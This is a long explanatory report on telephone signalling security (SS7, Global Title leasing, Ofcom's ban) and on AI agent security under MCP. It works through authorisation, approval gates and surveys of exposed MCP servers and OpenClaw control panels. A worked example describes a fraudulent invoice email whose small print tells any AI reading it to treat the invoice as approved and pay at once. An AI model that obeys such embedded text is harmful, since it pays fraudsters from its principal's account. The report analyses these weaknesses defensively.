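Engineers called 3GPP's scheme MAPsec, after the part of SS7 that handles mobile operations such as location updates. Two networks that adopted it first agreed on secret keys. The sender then used a key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver repeated the calculation. If the codes matched, the message came from someone who held the key, and nobody had changed it on the way. MAPsec could also encrypt the contents. A few years later 3GPP published a broader version, TCAPsec, which ran in gateways at the edge of each network so operators would not have to upgrade every exchange.

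If the Kenyan and Portuguese networks both adopted MAPsec, an impostor could no longer send the Kenyan network a message in the Portuguese network's name. But the Kenyan network would have many other roaming partners, most of which had not adopted MAPsec. It could reject their unprotected messages, but then its customers would lose service in those countries. If it accepted them, the impostor could pose as one of those partners instead. 3GPP included a setting that let networks fall back to unprotected messages. Operators could hardly have introduced MAPsec gradually without this setting, but it meant that the first to pay for MAPsec would get little protection until almost everyone else had paid too.

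Nobody had the power to make every operator in the world do that. The case for spending probably also weakened as time passed, because operators expected newer networks to replace SS7 eventually. By 2019 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had given up on a new version of the protocol. In a passage quoted by Ofcom, the centre said it was "impractical to expect a change in the standard for SS7" and that it would look for other ways to protect users of British networks.

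Much of the abuse could have continued even if every operator had adopted MAPsec. It would have stopped outsiders from forging an operator's address, but the Saudi operators could still have tracked phones under their own names. If a company leased a Global Title and sent its messages through the lessor's equipment, that equipment would probably have added the lessor's valid authentication code to every message.

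### What a firewall can check

Operators put more effort into signalling firewalls, which they can install without anyone else's agreement. How well a firewall works depends on the operation requested in the message.

| Message from outside | What the firewall can check | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A command that only the operator's own equipment should send | Whether it came from another network | Messages deliberately malformed to confuse the filter |
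| A request that a foreign operator may make about its own customers | Whether the phone belongs to one of that operator's customers | Tracking by the customer's own operator |
| A report that a foreign network is now serving the phone | Whether the customer could have travelled there since the phone's last known location | False reports of plausible journeys |
| A query needed to deliver a text | Whether the sender has a history of delivering texts | Tracking by a company that also delivers texts |

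A firewall can fairly easily block commands that should never come from outside the network. Checking whether a phone could plausibly have made a journey is harder, because the firewall has to know where the phone was last and how long the trip should take. If it gets this wrong, a real traveller's phone won't work when she arrives.

Operators have a good defence against the last problem in the table. The Kenyan network can reply to every text-delivery query with an address of its own, accept the text itself and pass it on to wherever the phone is, so the sender never learns which exchange is serving the phone. Engineers call this home routing, and it would have stopped the private investigator in the earlier example. But it requires extra equipment and protects only against this one type of lookup.

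Ofcom concluded that firewalls and monitoring could not completely secure a network, partly because some attacks use the same message types as legitimate services. Attackers also spread their requests over many addresses, called Global Titles, so no single sender looks suspicious. Enea told Ofcom that trackers had followed someone in Latin America for about two years using hundreds of Global Titles, and that several of the most active were British. On a single day in February 2024, Enea also saw groups of British Global Titles being used together against the same target, sometimes alongside foreign ones.

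Enea sells firewalls, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and outsiders cannot check them because its report to Ofcom is unpublished. But Citizen Lab found the same tactic in records from a different supplier.

The British government's security code now tells operators to treat incoming signalling as untrusted, whereas SS7's designers assumed it could be trusted. The code sets out protective measures in stages from March 2024 to March 2028, and the last stage falls more than 19 years after Engel's first demonstration. Companies with relevant turnover below £50 million are not covered.

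### Diameter repeated the mistake

4G gave the industry a chance to replace SS7 with a more secure protocol. Its signalling protocol, Diameter, supports encryption and authentication, and the 2003 specification prohibits running it without them. Operators often leave them out anyway on connections to other networks. They exchange Diameter traffic over private networks run by transit carriers, which probably makes encryption seem unnecessary, though SS7's designers had also relied on a private network to keep outsiders out.

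Switching the encryption on would help only to a limited extent, because it protects one link at a time. A request from Portugal to Kenya may pass through two carriers, each of which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next link. The Kenyan network can then verify which carrier delivered the request, but it has to trust that carrier about who originally sent it.

The designers of 5G went further by specifying a gateway at the border of each network, called a security edge protection proxy, that authenticates the gateway at the other end and encrypts the traffic between them. They also allowed for the intermediaries that many operators depend on. In one mode, a transit company can change parts of a message but must sign each change, so the recipient can see who made it.

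These gateways protect roaming only when both operators run a full 5G core, the central equipment that manages subscribers and connections. Many networks that advertise 5G combine 5G radio masts with a 4G core, and most 5G roaming still uses Diameter. The gateways therefore cover only a small part of roaming so far, and an operator that installs one may have few partners that can connect to it. Early adopters of MAPsec would have had the same problem, but operators have other commercial reasons to buy a 5G core.

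### Can SS7 reach a phone on 4G or 5G?

CTIA's assurance that American 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7 may be accurate about how those networks work internally. But phone owners need to know whether someone with SS7 access can still locate their phones.

According to Ofcom, 4G and 5G phones in Britain also register with the older 2G and 3G networks so that they keep working outside 4G or 5G coverage. A tracker can use SS7 to locate such a phone even if its owner isn't using a 2G or 3G service at the time. Upgrading to a newer phone or network does not remove the exposure while the phone still registers with the older networks.

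Ofcom's account applies less well to the United States, where fewer phones have an old network at home to fall back on because the largest carriers shut down their 3G networks in 2022. But American customers still roam in countries that use 2G or 3G, and their operators need SS7 connections to serve them there. Ofcom expects British operators to keep SS7 access for the same reason, even after they close their own 2G and 3G networks, which they have promised to do by 2033. EPIC (2024) also warned that phones on upgraded networks may switch to SS7 for calls and texts.

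CTIA's assurance is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for early reconnaissance, although that claim came from a single anonymous source. The need to support roaming is better evidence that the exposure continues, though CTIA could reasonably reply that the exposure has shrunk.

### Who pays and who is harmed

Ofcom describes Global Title leasing as a market failure. The lessor collects the rent, while the harm usually falls on another network's customers, often in another country. Ofcom cites a case, reported by the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports, in which someone used leased addresses to extract data, including location data, from the phone of a journalist in Mexico. The journalist was murdered the next day, though Ofcom does not say that the tracking led to the murder. The journalist had no contract with the lessor, and so could not have switched to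 a more careful one.

Leasing also harmed the reputation of British numbers. Enea ranked +44 as the world's sixth most threatening country code between January 2020 and February 2024, and no other G7 country was in the top ten. All British operators shared this harm, including those that had never leased an address, so it gave each lessor little reason to stop.

An operator has more incentive to filter incoming messages, since doing so protects its own customers, but the incentive is still weak. A customer whose phone stops working abroad will complain, and the operator loses roaming revenue in the meantime, whereas a customer who has been tracked will probably never know. An operator that judges its firewall by complaints will therefore tend to let doubtful messages through.

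### The industry's code and Ofcom's ban

In March 2023 the GSMA published a code of conduct for leasing Global Titles. It strongly recommended that members not lease them. It asked members that still did so to check their customers, route all of the customers' traffic through their own networks, and block any message types that the agreed service did not need. Lessors also had to declare their lessees to other operators and keep records so that others could investigate abuse.

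These were sensible measures, but GSMA could not compel anyone to adopt them. Two years later, no member that leased out addresses had publicly signed up to the code. Seven members had declared themselves "supporters" and said they did no leasing beyond what the code permitted. None of the lessors that Ofcom questioned had fully implemented the code, and at least three had not implemented any of it.

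Full compliance might not have been enough either. The four largest lessors all appeared in Enea's evidence of malicious signalling, including the one that Ofcom thought had the most thorough checks. Larger lessors have more customers and so more chances to appear, but the finding still suggests that careful lessors miss a good deal of malicious signalling.

Several companies asked Ofcom to regulate leasing rather than ban it. They suggested making the code compulsory, keeping a register of lessees or banning only sub-leases. Jersey Airtel, whose network Citizen Lab later identified as a repeated entry point for tracking, wanted lighter requirements for small operators, which it said might struggle with the cost. Ofcom replied that lighter requirements would create a loophole.

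Ofcom's main objection to regulated leasing was that it would be hard to enforce. To punish a careless lessor, Ofcom would have to show that someone had misused an address, often against a network abroad, and that the lessor had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A ban requires much less evidence because the lease itself is the offence.

The ban also affected fairly few companies. Four lessors held 74 of the 81 leases with outside companies, and Ofcom found that most virtual operators and business-texting companies managed without leased addresses. It banned new leases from 22 April 2025 and allowed existing ones to continue until 22 April 2026. Two groups of customers had until 22 October 2026, because moving them to other arrangements was technically difficult and Ofcom had no evidence that anyone had misused their addresses. Operators may still share addresses with companies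 in their own corporate group, and with suppliers that use them only to serve the operator.

Ofcom's ban leaves attackers other options. Ofcom has no power over operators in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, although Jersey's regulator said it was inclined to follow Ofcom and Guernsey's regulator consulted on a ban. British operators can still lease foreign addresses where foreign rules allow it. The ban also does not cover operators that relay a customer's messages after replacing the customer's address with their own. Ofcom warned that this practice carries more risk than alternatives such as programming interfaces, because the customer can still direct SS7 messages.

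The final deadline passed only about six weeks ago, so it is too early to judge how much abuse the ban has stopped. Less malicious traffic from British addresses would be encouraging, but some of it may move to other countries' addresses. Citizen Lab has already traced tracking requests to addresses in Sweden and Rwanda, where Ofcom's rules don't apply.

### American regulators

CTIA and Kevin Briggs gave their conflicting accounts to the FCC's 2024 inquiry into SS7 tracking, but the United States still has no equivalent of Ofcom's ban. In January 2025, after the discovery of Salt Typhoon, the FCC ruled more broadly that an existing wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks.

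The ruling lasted ten months. On 12 November 2025 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Mark Warner, wrote to the heads of homeland security and national intelligence, urging them to call for "mandatory minimum cybersecurity standards" from the FCC. Eight days later the FCC, now under a Republican majority, withdrew its ruling.

In September 2026 Warner and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a voluntary approach. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reports that their bill would bring companies and government agencies together to write best practices within 18 months of passage. They would review the practices every two years and after major incidents. Companies could also choose to have independent assessors certify them.

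Cruz argued that "rigid federal mandates" quickly become outdated. He has a point, since attackers change their methods to get past filters. But GSMA's code was voluntary too, and the companies it was mainly meant to restrain did not sign it. Certification might work better if large customers, such as government departments, refused to buy from carriers without it. It would do less to protect people who are tracked through a company they have never dealt with.

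### The report that CISA withheld

In June 2022 outside experts finished a 111-page report for CISA on American telephone networks, but the public did not see it until 19 November 2026. Its title is probably *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*. Bloomberg, which reviewed the report, and the senators' letter both use "Insecurity", and Wyden's staff had read the report. EPIC, which obtained it, calls it *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022*.

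The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks and called the situation "perilous", according to the Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. It said few people yet understood that attackers could easily compromise the networks from anywhere in the world. Much of it concerned SS7, but it also covered Diameter, so its warnings extended to equipment that carriers were not about to retire. It recommended greater regulation of the industry.

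In July 2022, Wyden began asking CISA to publish the report, which was unclassified but which CISA had marked "For Official Use Only". In *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*, Wyden says the agency let his staff read it at its office in 2023 but refused to give them copies. EPIC requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2024 and sued in June 2025. Wyden meanwhile held up the confirmation of CISA's proposed director.

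In July 2025 a CISA spokesperson said the agency intended to release the report "with proper clearance" (Communications Daily, *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities*, 2025). It had not done so by that November. CISA argued in court that the report contained privileged information. EPIC eventually received a redacted version.

Briggs, who had helped to commission the report, told Bloomberg that his superiors blocked its release because its criticisms would damage CISA's relationship with the telecoms industry. He lost his job in the 2025 federal cuts, and CISA declined to comment, so this is only his side of the story. If true, his account would help to explain his unusual 2024 filing to the FCC, which ended "much more could be said", according to IT Brew's *CISA official warns US telecom networks are vulnerable to spying* (2024).

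CISA gave a different reason for not acting on the recommendations, saying that the report made technical claims without the information needed to verify them. An agency should be wary of proposing new regulation based on claims it cannot check, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether CISA's objection is fair. But CISA had commissioned the work and had four years to ask for the evidence or test the claims itself.

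Wyden has said that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards that could have prevented Salt Typhoon. This is doubtful, because Congress might not have acted, and rules aimed at SS7 would not have kept out hackers who seem to have got in by other means. Broader standards might have helped.

CTIA responded that the report contained no new findings affecting the security of US networks, and that the industry had already dealt with the SS7 vulnerability through best practices and investment. CISA objected that it could not verify the report's claims. Both objections could be right about different parts of the report, but neither is evidence that the carriers' defences work.

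## What is the control plane of an AI agent, and who can reach it?

An AI agent has no single control plane. Telephone engineers moved commands from the voice channel to a separate network, but the text that directs an agent arrives by several routes, some of which also carry ordinary content. An agent's behavior depends on its user's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the emails and web pages it reads, its permission settings, and the passwords and keys it holds. Different people can change each of these, including some who have never dealt with the agent's owner.

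Suppose a small building firm uses an agent for its accounts. The agent can read the firm's mailbox, look up orders and invoices in its records, and make payments from its bank account. The bookkeeper gives it instructions in plain English, such as "deal with this morning's invoices".

### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

The firm's agent reaches all three tools through MCP. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026.

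Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application the bookkeeper uses, and it connects the language model to everything else. Each server offers tools, and the firm has three servers, for mail, records and payments. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, so the firm's host runs three clients. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to read all of it or see into the other servers.

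When the bookkeeper gives the agent a task, it goes roughly like this:

1. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description of what it does, and the inputs it needs.
2. The host gives the model these descriptions along with the bookkeeper's request.
3. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends the server a tool call containing the tool's name and the inputs, such as an invoice number.
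4. The server does the work and returns a result.
5. The host passes the result to the model, which either chooses another tool or reports back to the bookkeeper.

A single request may take many rounds of this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and use them without the user naming them.

A local server runs on the bookkeeper's computer, while a remote server runs on someone else's and communicates over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers have the same privileges as the client, so a program the firm installed to look up invoices could read every file the bookkeeper can open, unless the host confines it. A remote server doesn't have this direct access, but its operator can change it without the firm noticing.

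Even this small firm relies on several other organisations. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that an MCP deployment is rarely a simple exchange between a user and an application, and that trust may cross company boundaries.

### Who can change what the agent does

| Channel | Who should control it | Who else may be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The firm that set up the agent, and the bookkeeper who uses it | Anyone who gets into their accounts |
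| Tool descriptions | The developer of each MCP server | Anyone who takes over the server |
| Tool results | The server, which returns what the tool found | Anyone who can email the firm or edit a page the agent reads |
| Permission settings and approval prompts | The bookkeeper or the firm's administrator | Programs that can edit the settings, and servers that make a risky tool look harmless |
| Stored credentials | The service that issued them, and the user who agreed | Anyone who copies them, including other programs on the same computer |
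| Settings files and administration consoles | The firm's administrator | Installers, other programs on the computer, and anyone who steals the administrator's login |
| Tool registries and software updates | The developers who publish there | Impostors, and anyone who takes over a developer's account |

Tool results are the easiest of these for a stranger to reach. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can add text to the model's input, without the leased address or signalling connection that an SS7 attacker needed.

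Tool descriptions serve as both documentation and instructions, because the model relies on them to decide when and how to use each tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares them to code that a program loads from elsewhere while it is running. Web browsers do this constantly, but a browser can identify which site a script came from and restrict what it does. It is much harder for an agent to identify where an instruction came from.

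Descriptions can also change after the firm has approved them. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that the operator of a remote server can rewrite them at any time. With a local server, the user has to install an update first, which gives the firm a chance to check what changed, though Schneider thinks few people do. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change. It recommends, but does not require, that the server notify clients of changes if they have requested these notifications.

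A tool's name doesn't reliably identify it. Two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the servers may also share a name.

A settings file may contain the command that starts a local server, in which case anyone who can edit the file can choose what software runs on the bookkeeper's computer. If a client offers one-click installation, the official guidance requires it to show the user the exact command and get explicit approval before running it. This protects the bookkeeper only if she can recognize a dangerous command.

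Larger companies may prefer to manage agents centrally. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a company control access through the system its staff already use to log in. An administrator could cut off a suspicious server for everyone at once. But an intruder with the administrator's account could give every employee's agent access to a server that none of them had chosen.

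### What the current specification requires

The specification uses "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) describes an earlier version as having few unconditional requirements and many optional or conditional clauses, which let it suit very different agents. The July version still leaves much optional. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, so a server need not check who is calling it.

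If the firm's payment server uses MCP's authorisation, it refuses the client's first request and tells the client where to get permission. The client opens the bookkeeper's web browser at an authorisation server, which might belong to the bank or to a company that handles logins. She signs in and approves the connection, and the client receives an access token, which it must attach to every later request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions, such as permission to read files but not change them. When the agent attempts something its scopes do not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask her to approve it.

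Under the rules on tokens, a server must check that a token was issued for it, reject any other, and never pass one on to another service. A dishonest mail server should therefore be unable to use the agent's mailbox token at the bank. However, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that tying tokens to one server works only when the authorisation server supports it.

The rules on scopes are looser. A client should request only the permissions it needs, but if the server does not specify them, the client requests every scope the server lists. The official guidance justifies this on the grounds that a general-purpose client usually has too little information about a particular service to choose. In practice, that leaves the choice to the bookkeeper, who may have even less information about the service.

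A token also does not always show who is behind a request. Schneider warns that an MCP server cannot tell which user made a request, which is true if the server does not use authorisation or everyone in the office shares one key. The server then cannot distinguish the bookkeeper from a trainee, but it can identify a user who has her own token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients should now identify themselves in each request, but this identifies only the software, and the client supplies the name itself.

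MCP's authorisation rules cover only connections that use HTTP, the web's standard protocol. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the host should instead take its credentials from the settings of the computer it runs on. The official guidance recommends this direct connection because it allows only the client access to the server. This protection assumes that nobody else can reach the server, just as SS7's designers assumed that outsiders could not reach the telephone network. The assumption is more reasonable for two programs on one computer than for thousands of companies, but it fails if the computer is also running malicious software.

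The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, control access and limit how often anyone can call a tool. It only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show her the inputs first, check results before passing them to the model and keep a log. It also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

A host that lets an agent pay invoices without asking anyone can still comply with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A draft of the July specification's overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, and the same page explains that such words are binding only in capitals. The page also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

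This flexibility is useful because nobody wants to approve every weather forecast an agent looks up. But the firm cannot infer from "supports MCP" that a product will ask for approval before it spends money. The firm's software also may not follow the July rules yet. On the day the rules were released, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support as still being rolled out across its products.

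### How products limit what an agent may do

Access tokens let an agent act for a user without holding her password, and narrow scopes limit the damage if someone steals a token. Products also use allow-lists, which name the tools an agent may use, or may use without asking. A server can similarly list only the tools that the agent's token permits, so an agent with read-only access would never see the payment tool.

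Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval*, documentation from an open-source project, distinguishes two other controls. A sandbox limits the resources a tool can reach, such as files or websites, while approval pauses an individual call until a person accepts or declines it. A sandbox might stop the invoice tool from reading the firm's personnel files, but it would not prevent an improper payment, because the payment tool has to be able to reach the bank.

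Some companies enforce these limits at a gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers. Microsoft's draft specification, *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), covers intercepting tool calls, scanning the responses, and detecting changes to a tool's definition. The July specification made gateways easier to build. Each remote request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block the call without reading the rest of the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

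A gateway can also handle approvals. *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) describes a product from the software company TrueFoundry that holds selected tool calls and asks someone to approve them. The building firm could use something like this to send every payment above £1,000 to a director for approval. The rule would apply whichever host the bookkeeper used, as long as the agent could reach the bank only through the gateway.

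Firms still have to check that an approval setting covers the tools they think it does. In January 2026 the makers of Agno, a toolkit for building agents, announced that its list of tools requiring confirmation "now correctly applies" to MCP tools. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) says the change restored predictable approval, so some tools on the list may previously have run without approval.

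Approval also depends on how carefully the person giving it reads each request. A bookkeeper who has to approve eighty tool calls a day will probably stop reading them, but may give each one some thought if only payments need approval.

Under the July rules, a server can also ask for confirmation by responding to a tool call with a request for more information from the user. The client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before an agent creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data. But the answer comes back through the client, so the server has to trust that a person gave it. For better evidence, a bank could contact the bookkeeper through its own app.

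The right permissions are hard to choose in advance because they depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on an entry in a project's issue tracker and then to summarise it. The first task requires permission to write in one comment box, and the second requires no write permission. Most permission settings are much less precise. If the building firm wants its agent to pay invoices, it will probably give the agent payment access all day, including while the agent reads email from strangers.

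### An invoice from arrival to payment

A timber merchant emails the firm an invoice for £4,800, and the bookkeeper asks the agent to deal with it. In this example, all three servers are remote and use MCP's authorisation. The table shows what each stage checks about the sender, the sender's authority and the content.

| Stage | Sender | Authority | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The mail system may check that it came from the domain it claims | No check | A filter looks for spam and viruses |
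| The agent reads the email | The mail server checks the agent's token | The token must allow it to read mail | The host should check the text before the model sees it |
| The agent looks up the order | The records server checks the agent's token | The token must allow it to read records | The model compares the invoice with the order |
| The agent requests payment | The payment server checks the agent's token | The token must allow payments, and the host may ask the bookkeeper | The server checks that the amount and account number are valid |

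The sender is the timber merchant at the first stage and the agent at every later one. The payment server can confirm that the request came from the firm's agent and that the agent is allowed to make payments, but not whether the account number came from the firm's own records or from an email that arrived ten minutes earlier.

Now suppose the email is from a fraudster posing as the timber merchant. It gives a new account number and, in small print, an instruction for any AI system reading it to treat the invoice as already approved and pay at once. If the agent obeys, the fraudster has succeeded by prompt injection, meaning that the agent has wrongly treated text it was reading as an instruction to follow.

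The new account number alone would be ordinary invoice fraud. It is a false statement about where the merchant banks, and such statements deceive human bookkeepers too. The small print gives an order, which its author has no right to do. A human bookkeeper would find the order odd, but the model receives it as text alongside the bookkeeper's own request.

The agent cannot ignore everything in an email that resembles an instruction. A merchant sending an honest invoice might ask the firm to quote a reference number or pay by Friday, and the bookkeeper would want the agent to do both. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest that prompt injection differs from a helpful change of plan in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. The merchant may reasonably choose the reference number, but only the firm can decide that an invoice no longer needs approval.

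A well-trained model might recognise the trick most of the time, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model blocks 99 per cent of improper actions, attackers can still exploit the remaining one per cent. An email costs almost nothing to send, so the fraudster can keep rewording it or try a hundred other firms.

The token checks would not stop the fraud, because the payment request does come from the firm's agent. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, trace this to a general limit of conventional access control, which checks an identity, grants it fixed permissions, and takes little account of why the holder is using them. The bookkeeper could still stop the payment if the host asked her to approve it, but she would probably approve a prompt that read only "Pay timber merchant £4,800?" The approval step would work best if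 the prompt showed the new account number beside the one in the firm's records.

### When the invoice comes from another agent

The timber merchant may eventually have its own agent, which sends invoices straight to the firm's agent. Developers have written separate protocols that let agents communicate and work together. The best known is probably Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. IBM had released a similar one, the Agent Communication Protocol, a month earlier.

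As with SS7, the firm could verify which company sent a message and still not know what that company is allowed to ask the firm's agent to do. The merchant's agent might also pass on text it had read elsewhere, so a prompt injection could reach the firm through a supplier it had good reason to trust.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A. They translated the written rules into mathematical models, had software search the models for unsafe sequences of events, and then tested many of the results on real software. They identified 35 problems in the specifications. Some of these are missing protections that Zheng and colleagues think the protocols should have, rather than violations of a protocol's own rules. Another 30 failures appeared only when they combined protocols or servers.

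They found that no protocol made anyone responsible for enforcing security across a combination, and this is the finding most relevant to the building firm. The firm needs a rule that text from outside must never authorise a payment. The mail server cannot enforce this rule because it does not handle payments, and the payment server cannot because it never receives the email. The host handles both, but MCP does not require it to have such a rule.

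## Are agents' tools and management interfaces already exposed?

Many are already exposed. In 2026 researchers found thousands of MCP servers on the open internet that would list their tools for anyone who asked, and tens of thousands of reachable control panels for personal AI agents. They also found that servers with a login often did little to check which program was connecting. There is much less evidence of harm. The two clearest cases, both from 2025, involved software the victims had chosen to connect, rather than servers someone had left open.

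### Counting open MCP servers

Suppose the building firm's records server is on the internet with no login. A stranger who found it could list its tools and use them to read the firm's invoices. He might not even need a password for the records system behind it. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes servers that require no credentials from callers but use their own stored credentials to reach the systems behind them.

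Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected systems, reports the largest count in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. On 28 April 2026 it found 12,520 MCP services without a login, at 8,758 addresses in 56 countries. Eight days later the total had passed 21,000, but Censys had started looking for MCP only on 24 April, so much of the rise probably came from its scanners finding servers that already existed.

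It sorted the services by the names of their tools and counted 1,056 that offered access to databases, 687 that offered control of the computer they ran on, 145 that handled email and similar messages, and nine that appeared to process payments. About 90 had tools whose names suggested they would run any command the caller sent.

But Censys only read the lists of tools and didn't try to use any. Some of the servers may be dummies, and others may ask for a personal key when someone calls a tool. One server was presented as a company's live system and displayed what looked like secret keys, but Censys concluded it was probably a decoy or a test. A count like this shows how many servers respond to strangers, which is an upper limit on how many would carry out a stranger's harmful request.

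In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidates from two search engines for internet-connected systems and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (41 per cent) offered their tools with no authentication. Another 29 per cent relied on a fixed key, and 30 per cent used OAuth, the web standard behind MCP's own authorisation rules. The confirmation step seems reliable, since a manual check of 100 servers found only one mistake.

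Zhou and colleagues then examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a real company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported it to the company and do not mention any sign that someone else had found it first.

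*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a smaller survey, reached a lower figure for open servers. It confirmed 640 servers in four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23 per cent) let callers use tools without credentials. Padilla gives more prominence to the finding that 92 per cent of the 414 servers he tested in depth lacked OAuth, but this is a poor measure of exposure because a server without OAuth may still require a key.

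Some of Padilla's other figures need checking. He writes that he tested only servers with no authentication requirement, which is hard to reconcile with the 23 per cent. He also reports 687 tools that run commands without authentication. Censys had put exactly 687 services in its system-control category in April, and two surveys of different things would be very unlikely to produce the same number by chance.

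Three days after Padilla's third scan, 193 of the 464 servers had disappeared, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. The servers he had rated critical were more likely to remain, with only nine of the 41 gone.

None of these surveys can cover servers inside company networks or on users' own computers, so they don't show how exposed the typical MCP server is. The servers that internet scans find are likely to be less carefully protected than the rest. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, an earlier study by the security company Knostic, found 1,862 servers on the internet, and every one that its researchers checked by hand listed its tools to anyone.

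### Control panels on the internet

The best evidence on exposed management interfaces comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread rapidly in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and can work with email, calendars, messaging apps and other services. The user directs it through a browser-based control panel that, by default, only that computer can reach.

Many users opened the panel to the internet anyway. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, attributes this to deliberate choice, cloud hosting and configuration mistakes. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed copies on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a secret token before a visitor could see or do anything.

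A token helps only if the software behind it is sound. By 9 February the security company SecurityScorecard had found exposed control panels at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries. It flagged 12,812 copies as having flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the computer running them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories about the software between 31 January and 15 April. That total partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Still, according to the study, an attacker who takes over OpenClaw's gateway, the component that connects the others, gains access to everything the gateway handles.

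Counts of exposed copies soon diverged. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz of the security company Bitsight, reported more than 30,000 copies seen between 27 January and 8 February. SecurityScorecard's February figure later reached 135,000, while Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to an article on longform.social. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 at around the same time, nearly eight times the Censys figure.

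Part of the difference comes from timing and method. A survey that adds up two weeks of results will find more than one that counts a single day, and a copy that moves to a new address may be counted twice. The 63,070 is probably the most reliable of the later figures, because Censys checked that the software answering was OpenClaw. Even so, it is a poor guide to what an intruder would find. According to the article on longform.social, thousands of the machines also ran databases, but nobody outside could tell whether these were empty.

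Criminals may have taken an interest in exposed agents. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies of OpenClaw to earlier data breaches, though this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them. Claw Times, reposting a VentureBeat story, describes an advertisement for access to a chief executive's computer. The seller promised all the executive's conversations with his OpenClaw assistant, along with his company's database. This would be serious harm if true, but the claim comes from a criminal trying to make a sale.

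### Who is looking for them?

In 2025 outsiders seemed to take little interest in MCP. The security company GreyNoise set up several decoy MCP servers, including one with a key left where an intruder could find it. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) relays that nobody attempted an attack specific to MCP.

By the following summer this had changed. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host that ran no AI software. The host received requests to start an MCP session from 49 addresses. Visitors also looked for files in which AI coding assistants store settings and passwords. Some of the 49 addresses may have belonged to researchers, since surveys such as those by Zhou and Padilla begin with the same kind of request.

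*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports more clearly hostile traffic to a decoy server at the University of Luxembourg. For eight weeks between May and July 2026, the server imitated various AI services, including gateways that pass requests to models and tools. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most addresses sent only one request, and many belonged to well-known scanning services. But three of them made 601 attempts to steal credentials through the imitation AI gateway.

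The attackers got nothing, because the decoy had no real credentials and ran nothing that visitors sent. All three addresses used closely related versions of the same program, and one person may have been behind them. Hammouchi and Lenzini do not generalise from a single server. Their result may also differ from GreyNoise's partly because the attacks exploited a feature of one gateway product that GreyNoise's decoys may not have imitated. Still, someone had built a tool for stealing from AI gateways and was improving it, since a version with more functions appeared three days after the first.

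### Servers that check the wrong thing

A login can fail too. When the building firm's bookkeeper connects her agent to a remote server, the server has to check both who she is and which program she is approving. Many servers let new programs register themselves automatically, because there are too many agents and applications to enrol by hand.

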